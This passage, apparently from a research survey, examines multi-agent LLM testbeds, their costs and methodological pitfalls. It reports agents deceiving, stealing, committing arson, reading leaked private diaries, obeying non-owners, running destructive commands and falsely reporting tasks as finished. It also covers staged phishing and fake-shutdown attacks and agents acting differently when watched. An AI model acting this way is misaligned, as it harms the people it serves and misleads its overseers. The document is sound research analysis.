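Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. A testbed can change either of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

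### Rotating models across personas

Many social simulations give each agent a persona (a character description in its prompt) and run all the agents on one base model. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) tested how much it matters which model plays which persona.

The agents in the simulated social network had personas taken from real accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each prompt contained the account's name, its biography and up to five of its old posts, but never the name of the base model. The agents ran on five open-weight models, which anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral's Magistral-Small, and versions of Qwen, GLM and Gemma. All five are small by current standards, with between 20 and 32 billion parameters.

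Two agents in such a network may behave differently because of their models or their personas. Researchers can separate these effects by rotation, in which the models swap personas between runs. Suppose a small world has a spy and a mediator, and researchers count thefts. In the first run, model A plays the mediator and steals twice, while model B plays the spy and steals ten times. After they swap, A steals eight times as the spy and B steals four times as the mediator. The first run alone makes B look far worse than A. Over both runs, A averages five thefts and B seven, so the model accounts for a difference of two. Spies average nine and mediators three, so the persona accounts for a difference of six.

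Roytburg and Ippolito divided the personas into one group per model, then rotated the models across the groups. With four models there are 24 possible assignments, and they used 12 of them with each of two sets of starting conditions.

Rotating models across personas can't separate a model's effect from that of a setting it always runs with. Roytburg and Ippolito switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, for example, so their results for Qwen might not hold with reasoning turned on. Similarly, if a model always runs in its own developer's harness, researchers would have to rotate every combination of model and harness across the personas to separate their effects.

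### Which models get attention

Each run lasted 100 steps. In each step, about 30 per cent of the agents saw a list of posts and could write a post or a comment. Roytburg and Ippolito's main analysis covers 214 runs: 100 with 20 agents on two models, 90 with 30 agents on three models, and 24 with 40 agents on four. Each model in a run had 10 agents.

To find out whether agents on model X favour posts by agents on model Y, they calculated

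H = observed share / expected share − 1

The observed share is the fraction of all comments that went from X's agents to Y's. The expected share is what random commenting would produce:

expected share = (n_X / n) × (n_Y / (n − 1))

where n is the total number of agents and n_X and n_Y are the numbers on each model. If X and Y are the same model, n_Y − 1 replaces n_Y, because comments on an agent's own posts do not count.

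With four groups of ten agents, the expected share is 10/40 × 10/39, or 0.064. If 10 per cent of all comments go from X to Y, H is 0.10/0.064 − 1, or about +0.56. Within a single group the expected share is 0.058, so the same 10 per cent gives an H of +0.73.

H also rises if X's agents comment more than other models' agents. Averaging over all the models that comment on Y largely removes this effect.

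By this measure gpt-oss was the clear favourite, and on average agents on each of the other four models also preferred its posts. In the two- and three-model runs that included it, its agents drew more comments than any other model's 94 per cent of the time and averaged 1.42 times their proportional share. Magistral did worst. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss and 8.9 when run on Magistral.

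Roytburg and Ippolito then calculated how much of the variation in comments per post each factor could explain, both for the agents they had fitted the calculation to and for agents they had held out.

| Models in the mix | Explained by base model | Explained by persona | Base model, held-out agents | Persona, held-out agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 7% | 7% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 15% | 3% |
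| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 32% | −7% |

A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average. For held-out agents, the base model and the persona were equally informative when the mix had two models, but the base model was far more informative with four models.

The base model mattered more in runs with more models, but diversity may not be the reason, because other things also changed. The four-model runs had twice as many agents as the two-model runs, and all of them included gpt-oss, which was in only 94 of the other 190 runs. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss explained 0.8 per cent of the variation with two models and 28.8 per cent with four, so much of the increase in the base model's effect may reflect how often gpt-oss, the favourite, took part.

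H has a similar problem, because it can rise even if the agents' preferences stay the same. Suppose a gpt-oss agent always attracts twice as many comments as any other agent. In a two-model run, gpt-oss gets two-thirds of the comments, or 1.33 times its fair share. With three models it gets half, or 1.5 times its fair share, and with four it gets 40 per cent, or 1.6 times. H would therefore rise from 0.33 to 0.50 to 0.60. The actual averages for comments from other models were about 0.27, 0.48 and 0.93. A constant preference could explain most of the first increase but not the second. The second increase also doesn't depend on one line-up, since extra four-model runs that included Gemma gave gpt-oss an H between 0.68 and 0.84.

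Which model was least popular depended on the line-up. Magistral came last in 23 of the 24 four-model runs without Gemma, but Gemma came last in 30 of the 39 runs that included it.

The testbed's rules also affected the outcome. If one model's agents wrote too large a share of the posts, the software temporarily stopped them from posting. When Roytburg and Ippolito turned this rule off, GLM's agents wrote 74 to 83 per cent of all posts. In a three-model mix, GLM then became the most commented-on model, and H for gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52. Individual gpt-oss posts had more appeal, but a model that posts constantly might get more attention on a network without such a rule.

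The appeal of gpt-oss seems to come from how it writes. Its posts were longer, and adjusting for length roughly halved its lead. Knowing an agent's base model barely improved Roytburg and Ippolito's predictions once they knew the length and vocabulary of its posts. A different prompt or a model update could therefore change which agents get attention. Comments do not measure cooperation, although attention affects whose claims and proposals reach the rest of a population.

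### Four uniform towns and a mixed one

In the first Emergence World study, Akkil and colleagues observed how agents treated each other over a longer period by running five copies of their virtual town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. All five towns had the same ten roles and the same rules against theft, violence and arson.

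The uniform towns turned out very differently from one another. In the Claude town, nobody died or committed a crime, and the agents added 32 articles to their constitution and cast 98 per cent of their votes in favour of proposals. The Gemini agents all survived too, but committed crimes throughout the 15 days. The Grok town recorded 183 crimes and all its agents were dead within four days, according to the trade publication Verdict. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never cast a vote, and all of them died.

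Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. If each model's agents had survived at the same rate as in their own town, all two Claude and three Gemini agents would have lived, and the others would have died. Both Claude agents apparently survived. If so, at least two of the three Gemini agents died.

The table shows what share of each model's actions was a punch, a theft or an act of arson.

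| Model | Uniform town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Akkil and colleagues call these changes normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained the Grok agents, and that being around worse-behaved agents made the Claude agents behave slightly worse.

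The evidence about Claude is thin. The 0.04 per cent represents three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoid. Claude may even have become more honest. In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception, mostly agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none. At that rate, two Claude agents would have produced three or four cases in the mixed town, but the researchers confirmed none. They caution that their method missed some lies.

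The drop for Grok is much larger, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 4.6 per cent covers all ten roles over the few days before the Grok town died out. The 0.4 per cent covers three roles (a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist) in a town that lasted the full 15 days. A fairer comparison would use only those three roles over the same opening days. Others could run it, because Akkil and colleagues have released their logs.

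Akkil and colleagues never rotated the roles, so roles may have affected the results a great deal. They argue that crime depended on the model, not the role, and point out that the risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions on Claude but in 3.6 per cent on Grok. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed town also differed widely. The resource strategist broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions and the conflict mediator in 0.6 per cent, although the mediator's role encouraged physical confrontations. The strategist and the behaviour analyst together committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes. With one agent per role, nobody can tell whether these differences came from the agents' roles, their early experiences or chance. Four mixed towns would be enough to run every role once on each model.

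Each agent's prompt also named the model it ran on, a detail Roytburg and Ippolito deliberately left out of their prompts. An agent told that it is Grok might behave the way its training data describes Grok.

To test normative drift, researchers would need to keep one agent fixed while changing its neighbours. They could place the same Grok intelligence specialist among nine other Grok agents in one town and nine Claude agents in another. They could then run towns with three or six Claude neighbours to see how many it takes to change the specialist's behaviour.

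Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't be used to rank the models. They ran each configuration several times and found the same general pattern, but report one representative run of each. To save money, they mostly used developers' smaller models. They also work for the company that built the platform, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### The second Emergence World study

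The sequel, which the company released on 15 September 2026, used newer and mostly larger models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes seven uniform towns and one mixed town, again with ten agents each. Each uniform town ran on one model: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, perhaps leaving out the mixed one.

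According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the Grok town again ended on the fourth day, after its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This town used a newer version of the model, so the first collapse is less likely to have been a fluke. But both versions ran on the same platform, so the problem could lie in how Grok models work with that harness.

The researchers staged three attacks on the towns. On day 4 they sent phishing messages that offered free credits and supplied code for the agents to run. On day 10 they forged a town hall notice saying that human lawmakers were about to shut the town down. On day 13 they introduced a search tool that let agents read each other's private diaries, and said openly that the material came from a hack.

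All ten Gemini agents encountered the phishing attack. One of them used the attacker's code to raise its own bank balance, and three days later burned down the bank because it believed this would create new money. When the diary search appeared, nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, but one agent ran 140 of them. Copies of a model evidently don't always act alike once they have different roles and days of different memories. Anthropic's copies had much more similar contexts when they chose the same branch name.

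In the GPT town, by contrast, no agent looked into another's notes. The agents ran 11 searches, all to find out what had leaked about themselves. They may have behaved alike because all ten were copies of the same model. But six minutes after the leak, one agent publicly promised not to search the others' diaries for blackmail material, and the rest may have followed its example. Researchers could repeat the leak without the public noticeboard to see whether the agents still avoided reading each other's notes.

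False beliefs persisted in the DeepSeek town after an agent had disproved them. The agents established within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no shutdown law existed. Yet over the next five days they referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times, and 56 of these references came from the agent that had published the correction. A mixed town might do better if another model were more inclined to act on the correction, but a single run of one mixed town would not be enough to show this.

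Emergence AI concluded that companies should build defences into the software around agents instead of relying on the agents' judgement. Qubit also notes that Emergence AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells services based on that approach. The data are public, however, so others can check them.

The clearest sign of influence between models in the sequel may be the phrase "cold read". Every town developed its own jargon, which started with one agent and spread to the others. In the Claude town, "cold" came to describe something done by a disinterested outsider, and a "cold read" was an independent check. Agents in the mixed town used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an outside check that settles a dispute. If the logs show that a Claude agent used the phrase first there, the other models probably picked it up from Claude.

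## Running large numbers of agents

The towns in Emergence World had ten agents each. Suppose researchers wanted a town of a thousand, with every agent acting once every ten minutes. Each agent would take 144 turns a day, and the whole town 144,000. At 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per turn, the town would use 1.44 billion input tokens and 72 million output tokens a day. At illustrative prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input would cost $5,760 a day and the output $1,440, for a total of $7,200. A 15-day run would cost $108,000. Comparing two conditions with five runs each would cost over $1 million, which is more than the largest grant in the current funding call.

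Developers often charge less for text that a model has recently read. If 8,000 of the 10,000 input tokens repeat from turn to turn and cost a tenth of the normal price, the daily bill falls to about $3,050.

The number of possible relationships between agents grows much faster than the cost of running the agents. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Even if every turn in the large town were a meeting between two agents who had never met, it would take three and a half days for every pair to meet once. Having each agent instead read a 50-token message from every other agent on every turn would add almost $29,000 a day. A large testbed therefore has to leave out most possible interactions, and which ones it leaves out affects the results.

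Running time is less of a problem than money. *Shachi* (2025), which describes a framework for such simulations, gives the running time as roughly

T × N × R / P

where T is the time per model call, N the number of agents, R the number of rounds and P the number of calls that run at once. With five-second calls, a day in the thousand-agent town would take more than eight days if the calls ran one at a time, but 12 minutes if a thousand ran at once. In a test with GPT-5, going from 50 to 500 agents raised the running time only from about eight minutes to nine. The number of calls, and so the bill, would still rise about tenfold.

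### Waking only some of the agents

The simplest way to save model calls is to let only some agents act in each step. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated social network that can imitate X or Reddit and hold up to a million agents. In the largest run, each step represented three minutes. Each of 196 accounts with large followings had a 10 per cent chance of acting in a step, and each of a million ordinary accounts had a 1 per cent chance.

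At those rates, about 55 per cent of the ordinary agents never acted during the 60-step run, 33 per cent acted once and 12 per cent acted more than once. A run like this can show how news spreads from popular accounts to a large audience, but very little retaliation, bargaining or reputation among ordinary agents, because an agent has to act at least twice to respond to how another treated it.

Activating every agent isn't necessarily more realistic, though. In smaller runs that imitated real cascades of reposts, Yang and colleagues set every agent's chance of acting to 100 per cent. The agents then acted so often that the simulated cascades matched the real ones less well.

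Other testbeds wake an agent when something happens to it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents on a closed social network. An agent took a turn when it received a notification or had been inactive for 30 minutes. In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Once a pair had been in contact for seven hours in a row, its chance of continuing was close to 90 per cent. The waking rule may have helped create these pairs, because each message gives its recipient a turn in which to reply. Researchers could check this by running the same agents on a fixed timetable.

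### Batches, delays and who acts first

Simulators usually send many model calls at once, so all the agents in a batch see the same snapshot of the world. If 100 agents in a batch see a café with one free table, all of them may head for it, whereas if they acted one after another, the second would see that the table was taken. Batching can therefore create a rush that would not otherwise happen, and it can keep agents from noticing a queue. The rush would probably be worse if the agents were copies of one model, since copies often make similar choices.

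The simulator has to apply the agents' replies in some order. If it uses the order of arrival and two agents want the same table, the faster one gets it. This would matter a great deal in Magentic Marketplace, where most assistants accepted the first proposal they received. In OASIS, one time setting gives earlier timestamps to actions that the software executes earlier within a step, and the Reddit-style ranking depends on those timestamps. Shuffling the replies before applying them would remove the advantage of speed, but researchers who want to study races would have to keep that advantage.

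Delays also depend on how many agents there are. *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested AgentSociety, a simulator of city life, on 24 graphics processors. The average model call took less than five seconds with 1,000 agents and more than two minutes with 30,000. If the simulated clock had kept running during these calls, agents in the larger population would have reacted far more slowly, and a researcher might have mistaken this for a social effect of crowding. AgentSociety avoids the problem by counting each round of turns as 300 simulated seconds, however long the calls take.

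Overloaded models also fail to reply. In one test with 3,000 agents, about 15 per cent of calls failed. The software retries failed calls, but an agent whose calls keep failing may miss its turn. Unless the log records failed calls separately, a missed turn could look like a decision to do nothing.

If every agent has to finish a step before any can start the next, the slowest model call delays them all. The scheduler in *AI Metropolis* (2024) lets some agents run ahead of others. With 1,000 agents in a busy simulated hour, it was almost four times as fast as a version that kept all agents in step. This is safe only if an agent that is behind can't affect one that is ahead. Designers can guarantee that more easily in a simulated town where agents have to meet in person than on a network where any agent can message any other.

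### Smaller neighbourhoods and shorter memories

A simulator can limit how much agents read by showing each of them only a few posts. The rule that selects the posts can determine whether anything spreads. When Yang and colleagues removed the recommendation system from OASIS, most cascades ended early, typically after one popular account had reached its own followers. Some entertainment topics still spread well because their fans already followed each other.

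The rule for selecting which messages agents see can also create divisions. In *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), agents discussed gun control. When they talked freely, 39 per cent became more polarised, compared with 52 per cent when they received only persuasive messages that matched their existing opinions. When they received only opposing messages, 89 per cent became more moderate. A testbed that saves tokens by showing agents only posts similar to their own could therefore produce polarisation by itself.

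Long memories also add to the bill. If each turn adds 500 tokens to an agent's history and the agent rereads all of it every turn, it rereads an average of about 36,000 tokens per turn over the first day. This would add more than $20,000 to that day's bill for the thousand-agent town. Designers therefore shorten or summarise what agents remember.

The calls in Piao and colleagues' performance tests averaged about 430 input tokens. At the prices above, such a call costs about a third of a cent, compared with five cents for the 10,000-token turn. But 430 tokens leave little room for a record of who helped or cheated whom. Alisch and colleagues found that giving one agent another's memories moved its behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the other agent's, slightly further than swapping the persona prompts did. Short memories are likely to suppress grudges, reputations and long-running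 deals. In *SCARCE*, for example, GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions only when they had memory.

### What the headline numbers count

Simulating a large population can take few model calls. In the most extreme case, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, using a framework called AgentTorch, in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*. The software groups agents with the same characteristics, such as age, gender and income, into archetypes. For each archetype, it queries a language model several times about whether such a person would go to work, and treats the share of "yes" answers as a probability. It then uses that probability to decide at random, separately for each member of the group, whether they go to work.

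| Simulator | Agents | Base model | Model calls | Calls per agent | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Yang and colleagues) | 1 million | Llama 3 8B | About 600,000 | 0.6 | 3 hours |
| AgentSociety (Piao and colleagues) | 10,000 | DeepSeek-V3 | About 54,000 | 5.4 | 5 rounds |
| AgentSociety (Zhang and colleagues) | 30,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | About 300,000 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| AgentTorch (Chopra and colleagues) | 8.4 million | GPT-3.5 | 400 per weekly decision | 1 per 21,000 agents | 4 months |

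The OASIS figure is an estimate based on the activation rates, at one call per activation. It is only about four times the number of calls the thousand-agent town would make in a day. All four base models are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

None of these runs shows that a million agents behave like a million people or a million deployed AI agents. Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real Twitter cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users. The error was around 30 per cent, and the simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. In the million-agent run, false versions of four news stories led to more related posts than the true versions, but the team had no real cascades of that size for comparison.

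AgentSociety's populations are large, but the agents rarely talk to each other. Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions among more than 10,000 agents. An average agent had about 492 interactions per simulated day, of which 466 retrieved information about the city and only 9 were messages to other agents. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 30,000 agents sent fewer than 100 messages per five-minute round. These performance tests show that the software can handle many agents, but they don't show how large populations behave when agents negotiate or conspire. Piao and colleagues also ran five social experiments, including one on gun control, and report that the outcomes matched real-world findings.

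For AgentTorch, Chopra and colleagues compared official employment data with the agents' willingness to work, and found that the two moved together in three of New York's five boroughs. A drawback of sharing model calls within a group of agents is that any error affects the whole group. With three yes-or-no answers, the estimated probability can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true probability is one half, all three answers will agree one time in four, and then either everyone in the group goes to work or nobody does. Asking more often makes this rarer, and Chopra and colleagues found that it significantly improved the results with GPT-3.5.

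AgentTorch is well suited to studying how large populations respond to the same conditions, such as an epidemic or a stimulus payment. It is a poor tool for studying cartels or feuds because the agents in a group share one prompt and keep no individual record of past partners or broken promises.

Easy tasks can also inflate agent counts. *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope* (2024) reports a simulation of a million agents that finished in 12 minutes on four devices. With a larger model and a more demanding prompt, it took 10.6 hours. According to Zhang and colleagues, AgentScope's large runs used extremely simple games, such as guessing two-thirds of the average number. By contrast, *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) describes a simulation of how culture spreads among about 100,000 agents. One round took 100 minutes and produced about three events per agent.

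### Proxy models

To train a small model as a proxy for a frontier model, researchers record what frontier agents saw and did, then train the small model to choose the same actions from the same inputs. They can also give the recorded inputs to several existing small models and pick the one whose choices most often match the frontier agents' choices.

The simulator in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) uses small distilled models as proxies for routine decisions and full-size models for complex reasoning. It also saves responses and reuses them when a query repeats. Unlike a discount for repeated input, this reuse can change agents' behaviour, because two agents with identical prompts will do exactly the same thing instead of sometimes choosing differently.

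A proxy can match a frontier agent on nearly every action and still miss rare actions that matter in a large population. If a frontier agent proposes a cartel on one turn in a thousand, a proxy that never does so can agree with it 99.9 per cent of the time. But a market of a thousand frontier agents would produce about one cartel proposal per round.

Small errors are most dangerous near a tipping point. Suppose every post reaches 20 agents, and each agent decides once whether to pass a false message on. Frontier agents do so 4 per cent of the time and proxies 6 per cent, so the two can agree on 98 per cent of decisions. The average number of new posts that each post leads to is

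R = readers × probability of passing it on

For the frontier agents, R is 20 × 0.04, or 0.8. Each generation of posts is smaller than the last, so one initial post leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts in all, with about 100 readers. For the proxies, R is 1.2. The message still dies out about two times in three. When it doesn't, it reaches about 31 per cent of the population, or 31,000 agents in a world of 100,000. If the proxies erred in the other direction, a dangerous message would look harmless, which would be worse for safety research.

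Proxies can also face situations unlike those they were trained on. Their training inputs were recorded in a world of frontier agents, but in a large simulation they respond mostly to other proxies. To catch such problems, researchers could run the same small world with the frontier model and then with the proxy, and compare group outcomes such as how far messages spread. They could then raise and lower the proxy's sharing rate slightly in the large world. If a change of two percentage points reverses the result, the proxy isn't accurate enough to settle the question.

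Alisch and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how hard it will be to find faithful proxies. They ran their main experiment with Qwen3.5-122B and repeated it with other models, none of them a distilled copy of Qwen. Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections and kept more lasting partners than agents on Qwen. Llama 4 Scout looked like a better substitute, since its networks were broadly similar to Qwen's. However, the emotions and traits that two agents expressed at first contact helped predict whether they would form a lasting pair with Qwen, but not with Llama. A proxy could therefore reproduce the overall shape of a network even if its agents form relationships for different reasons.

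### How results change with population size

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of population size. They asked the same 196 agents for advice about a fictional writer's career, first in a world with no other agents and then in worlds with 10,000 and 100,000 additional agents. The advice became more varied when the first 10,000 joined, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated it more helpful at each larger size.

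This may not require a large society. The recommendation system had many more posts to choose from in the larger worlds, so the 196 agents may simply have read better ones. Researchers could test this by showing the 196 agents posts saved from a larger world, without running the other agents in it.

A second experiment looked for herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes. Yang and colleagues gave some false posts an initial dislike and measured how strongly the comments disagreed with them. The dislike made no difference with 100 agents, but it clearly increased disagreement with 10,000. The smaller population wrote only about 14 comments per step, against 1,393 in the larger one, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. But disagreement also rose with population size, which the smaller random errors in a larger population would not explain. Agents in larger populations may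 have seen more critical comments before writing their own.

More agents make some averages more reliable. *GenSim* (2024) describes simulations of how users rate products, repeated ten times at each of four sizes. Results from the smallest simulations varied too much to be reproducible. If agents choose independently, a hundred times as many choices reduces the random error to a tenth. The error may not shrink this way when agents influence each other, because one early post can push a whole population in the same direction.

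Chopra and colleagues compared two ways of simulating a city of 8.4 million with 300 language model queries per step. One simulation used the queries to prompt 300 separate agents and scaled the results up to the whole city. Another used them for archetypes that covered all 8.4 million agents. A third simulation used simple rules and no language model.

| Type of agent | Population | Error in unemployment forecast | Error in infection forecast |
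|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Simple rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Individually prompted | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Simulating the full population with simple rules gave lower errors than simulating a small one with language-model agents. But each of the 300 agents represented 28,000 New Yorkers, so one extra infection among them added 28,000 cases to the city's total. The comparison is good evidence that 300 agents are too few to forecast an epidemic, but it does not show that individual prompting makes agents less realistic. The same budget would cover 100 rounds of a price-fixing experiment with three sellers, each with its own prompt and memory.

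## Closed and live environments

Researchers don't have to pay to run a large population of agents if one already exists. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The agents' owners ran them, so the researchers only had to collect the data, but they couldn't choose the models or restart the network from the same state. Contact with the outside world makes a testbed more realistic, but usually harder to control, less repeatable and less safe.

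### From sealed to open

Suppose researchers want to study agents that book flights and compete for the cheapest seats.

In a closed testbed such as Magentic Marketplace, the designers invent everything the agents deal with, such as airlines, fares and travellers, and the agents can't reach anything outside it. Researchers can restart the testbed from the same state repeatedly, and a dishonest agent can't cheat real people. But the agents encounter only the problems that the designers thought to include.

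Replayed data adds some of the untidiness of the real world. The agents might see the fares that airlines offered last March, and every population could be tested on the same month. However, recorded data doesn't respond to what the agents do. If a thousand agents buy the same cheap seats, the next fare is still the one recorded in March, so the testbed can't show how agents change a market. A model trained after March may also remember events that its agent is supposed to discover.

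Agents with read-only access to live data can see today's fares but cannot book. Emergence World's towns received live news and weather this way. No model can have memorised today's news, but runs on different days get different news, so researchers should run the conditions they are comparing at the same time. They can also save everything the agents read and replay it later. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that agents with internet access may look up an answer instead of working it out, and that the information available to them grows every year. Read-only access isn't entirely safe, because a web page can contain a prompt injection and every search sends some text to an outside company.

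Invited participants bring requests, mistakes and tricks that a designer might not have thought of. Volunteers could tell the agents where they want to fly, much as Anthropic's employees told their agents what to buy in Project Deal. But researchers can't recruit a million volunteers, and they can no longer repeat a run exactly because the volunteers remember the last one.

On an open network, the agents book real seats and deal with strangers, some of whom have agents of their own. The airlines' reactions are real, but mistakes also cause real damage that researchers may be unable to undo. The strangers also never agreed to take part.

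### Twenty people try to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 test in which twenty invited AI researchers interacted with six agents over two weeks. The organisers encouraged the researchers to try to break the agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with files and a command line, as well as email and access to the chat service Discord.

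One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email about the secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic alternative. Ash then reset its email setup and lost access to its mail, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. A simulated user might have given up after the first refusal and never exposed this failure.

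Other agents disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who weren't their owners, ran destructive commands or used up computing resources without limit. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Agents also spread unsafe practices and defamatory claims to each other, and these failures were the most relevant to the study of populations.

OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default so it can act on its own, but people initiated most of the agents' actions. One agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Scheduled tasks often failed until a software upgrade on 10 February, so the testbed changed partway through the study.

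Case studies like these show that a failure can occur, but not how often. One example refutes the claim that such agents never hand data to strangers, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. If the eleven case studies that Shapira and colleagues report came from 20 attempts, the rate would be 55 per cent, and if they came from 2,000, it would be about half a per cent. Shapira and colleagues did not aim to estimate rates. Even with a complete count, the rate would describe only expert attacks on a system that ignored OpenClaw's own security advice not to let untrusted people reach an agent through chat.

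The study can't be used to compare its two base models either. The four agents on one Discord server all ran on Kimi K2.5 and the two on the other ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so agents with different models also had different owners and shared a server with different agents.

### AI Village and open-world evaluations

The agents that Kozobarich observed in AI Village can use the open internet. AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025 and now runs for eight hours a day. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review by its organiser, AI Digest, lists 19 models that had taken part, with 11 agents running at once.

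When people could join the agents' chat, the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park, according to AI Village. After the organisers closed the chat to humans, the agents made $200 selling merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment. The drop in money doesn't measure the value of human help, because selling merchandise is a different task from raising donations and the models had changed. The donors matter too, as "It helps if your donors are human" says in the subtitle of *More capable AI, less money raised*, a May 2026 post on the AI Village blog.

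The organisers also decide which agents stay. They removed o3, an OpenAI model, because it had spread false information for months. This probably made the village more productive, but it ended a chance to study how a false claim spreads through a group. The organisers would have needed a second village without o3 to measure its effect.

Kapoor and colleagues classify AI Village as an "open-world evaluation", their term for a study in which researchers give agents a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, and read the logs closely. They argue that standard benchmarks can overstate agents' abilities, because developers can train models on similar tasks. Benchmarks can also understate those abilities, because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA.

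For their own evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, which Apple's approval alone would not have revealed. The run cost roughly $1,000, including $975 for checking whether Apple had replied, whereas a simulated reviewer could have replied at once.

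A single run can show that an agent can succeed or fail at a task. Kapoor and colleagues caution that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. They recommend that evaluators state exactly what they are measuring, rehearse, monitor agents in real time, record every intervention, publish logs and report costs.

Two of Kapoor and colleagues' choices are harder to defend in a testbed for populations. First, they told their agent that it was being evaluated, because an agent that completes a task can do it whether or not it knows about the test. But sellers that know they are being watched may refrain from a cartel they would otherwise join, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such awareness is mainly a problem for tests of alignment. Second, they allow people to help an agent past incidental obstacles, which would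 give that agent an advantage over the others when agents compete.

### Chirper

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X, but all its users are agents. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the people who create these agents can only watch them afterwards. Researchers therefore have less reason than on Moltbook to suspect that a person is behind a particular post.

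In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 Chirper agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to their own at the time. The similarity between connected agents then increased about sixfold over a year. This also happened among 4,805 agents that started without a character description, so initial descriptions cannot explain it.

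Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence. But a change of base model could also make posts across the whole platform more alike. A comparison with pairs of agents that never followed each other would help separate these explanations.

According to an automated classifier, 31 per cent of agents had written at least one toxic post. Toxic posts could still have been rare, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If all agents posted equally often and were equally prone to toxicity, one toxic post in about 600 would be enough to produce that figure.

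### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based forums. Researchers value it mainly because its agents weren't created for an experiment. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they also work as personal assistants and coding agents. However, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that their instructions are stored on their owners' machines, where researchers can't see them.

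Moltbook resembles human networks in some statistics. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that activity and popularity were very unequal and that interest in posts faded over time. But a feed that promotes popular posts could produce some of this inequality even if the agents never responded to each other as individuals. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts linked the agents, and concluded that Moltbook is either a thin imitation of human online behaviour or a very different form of social life.

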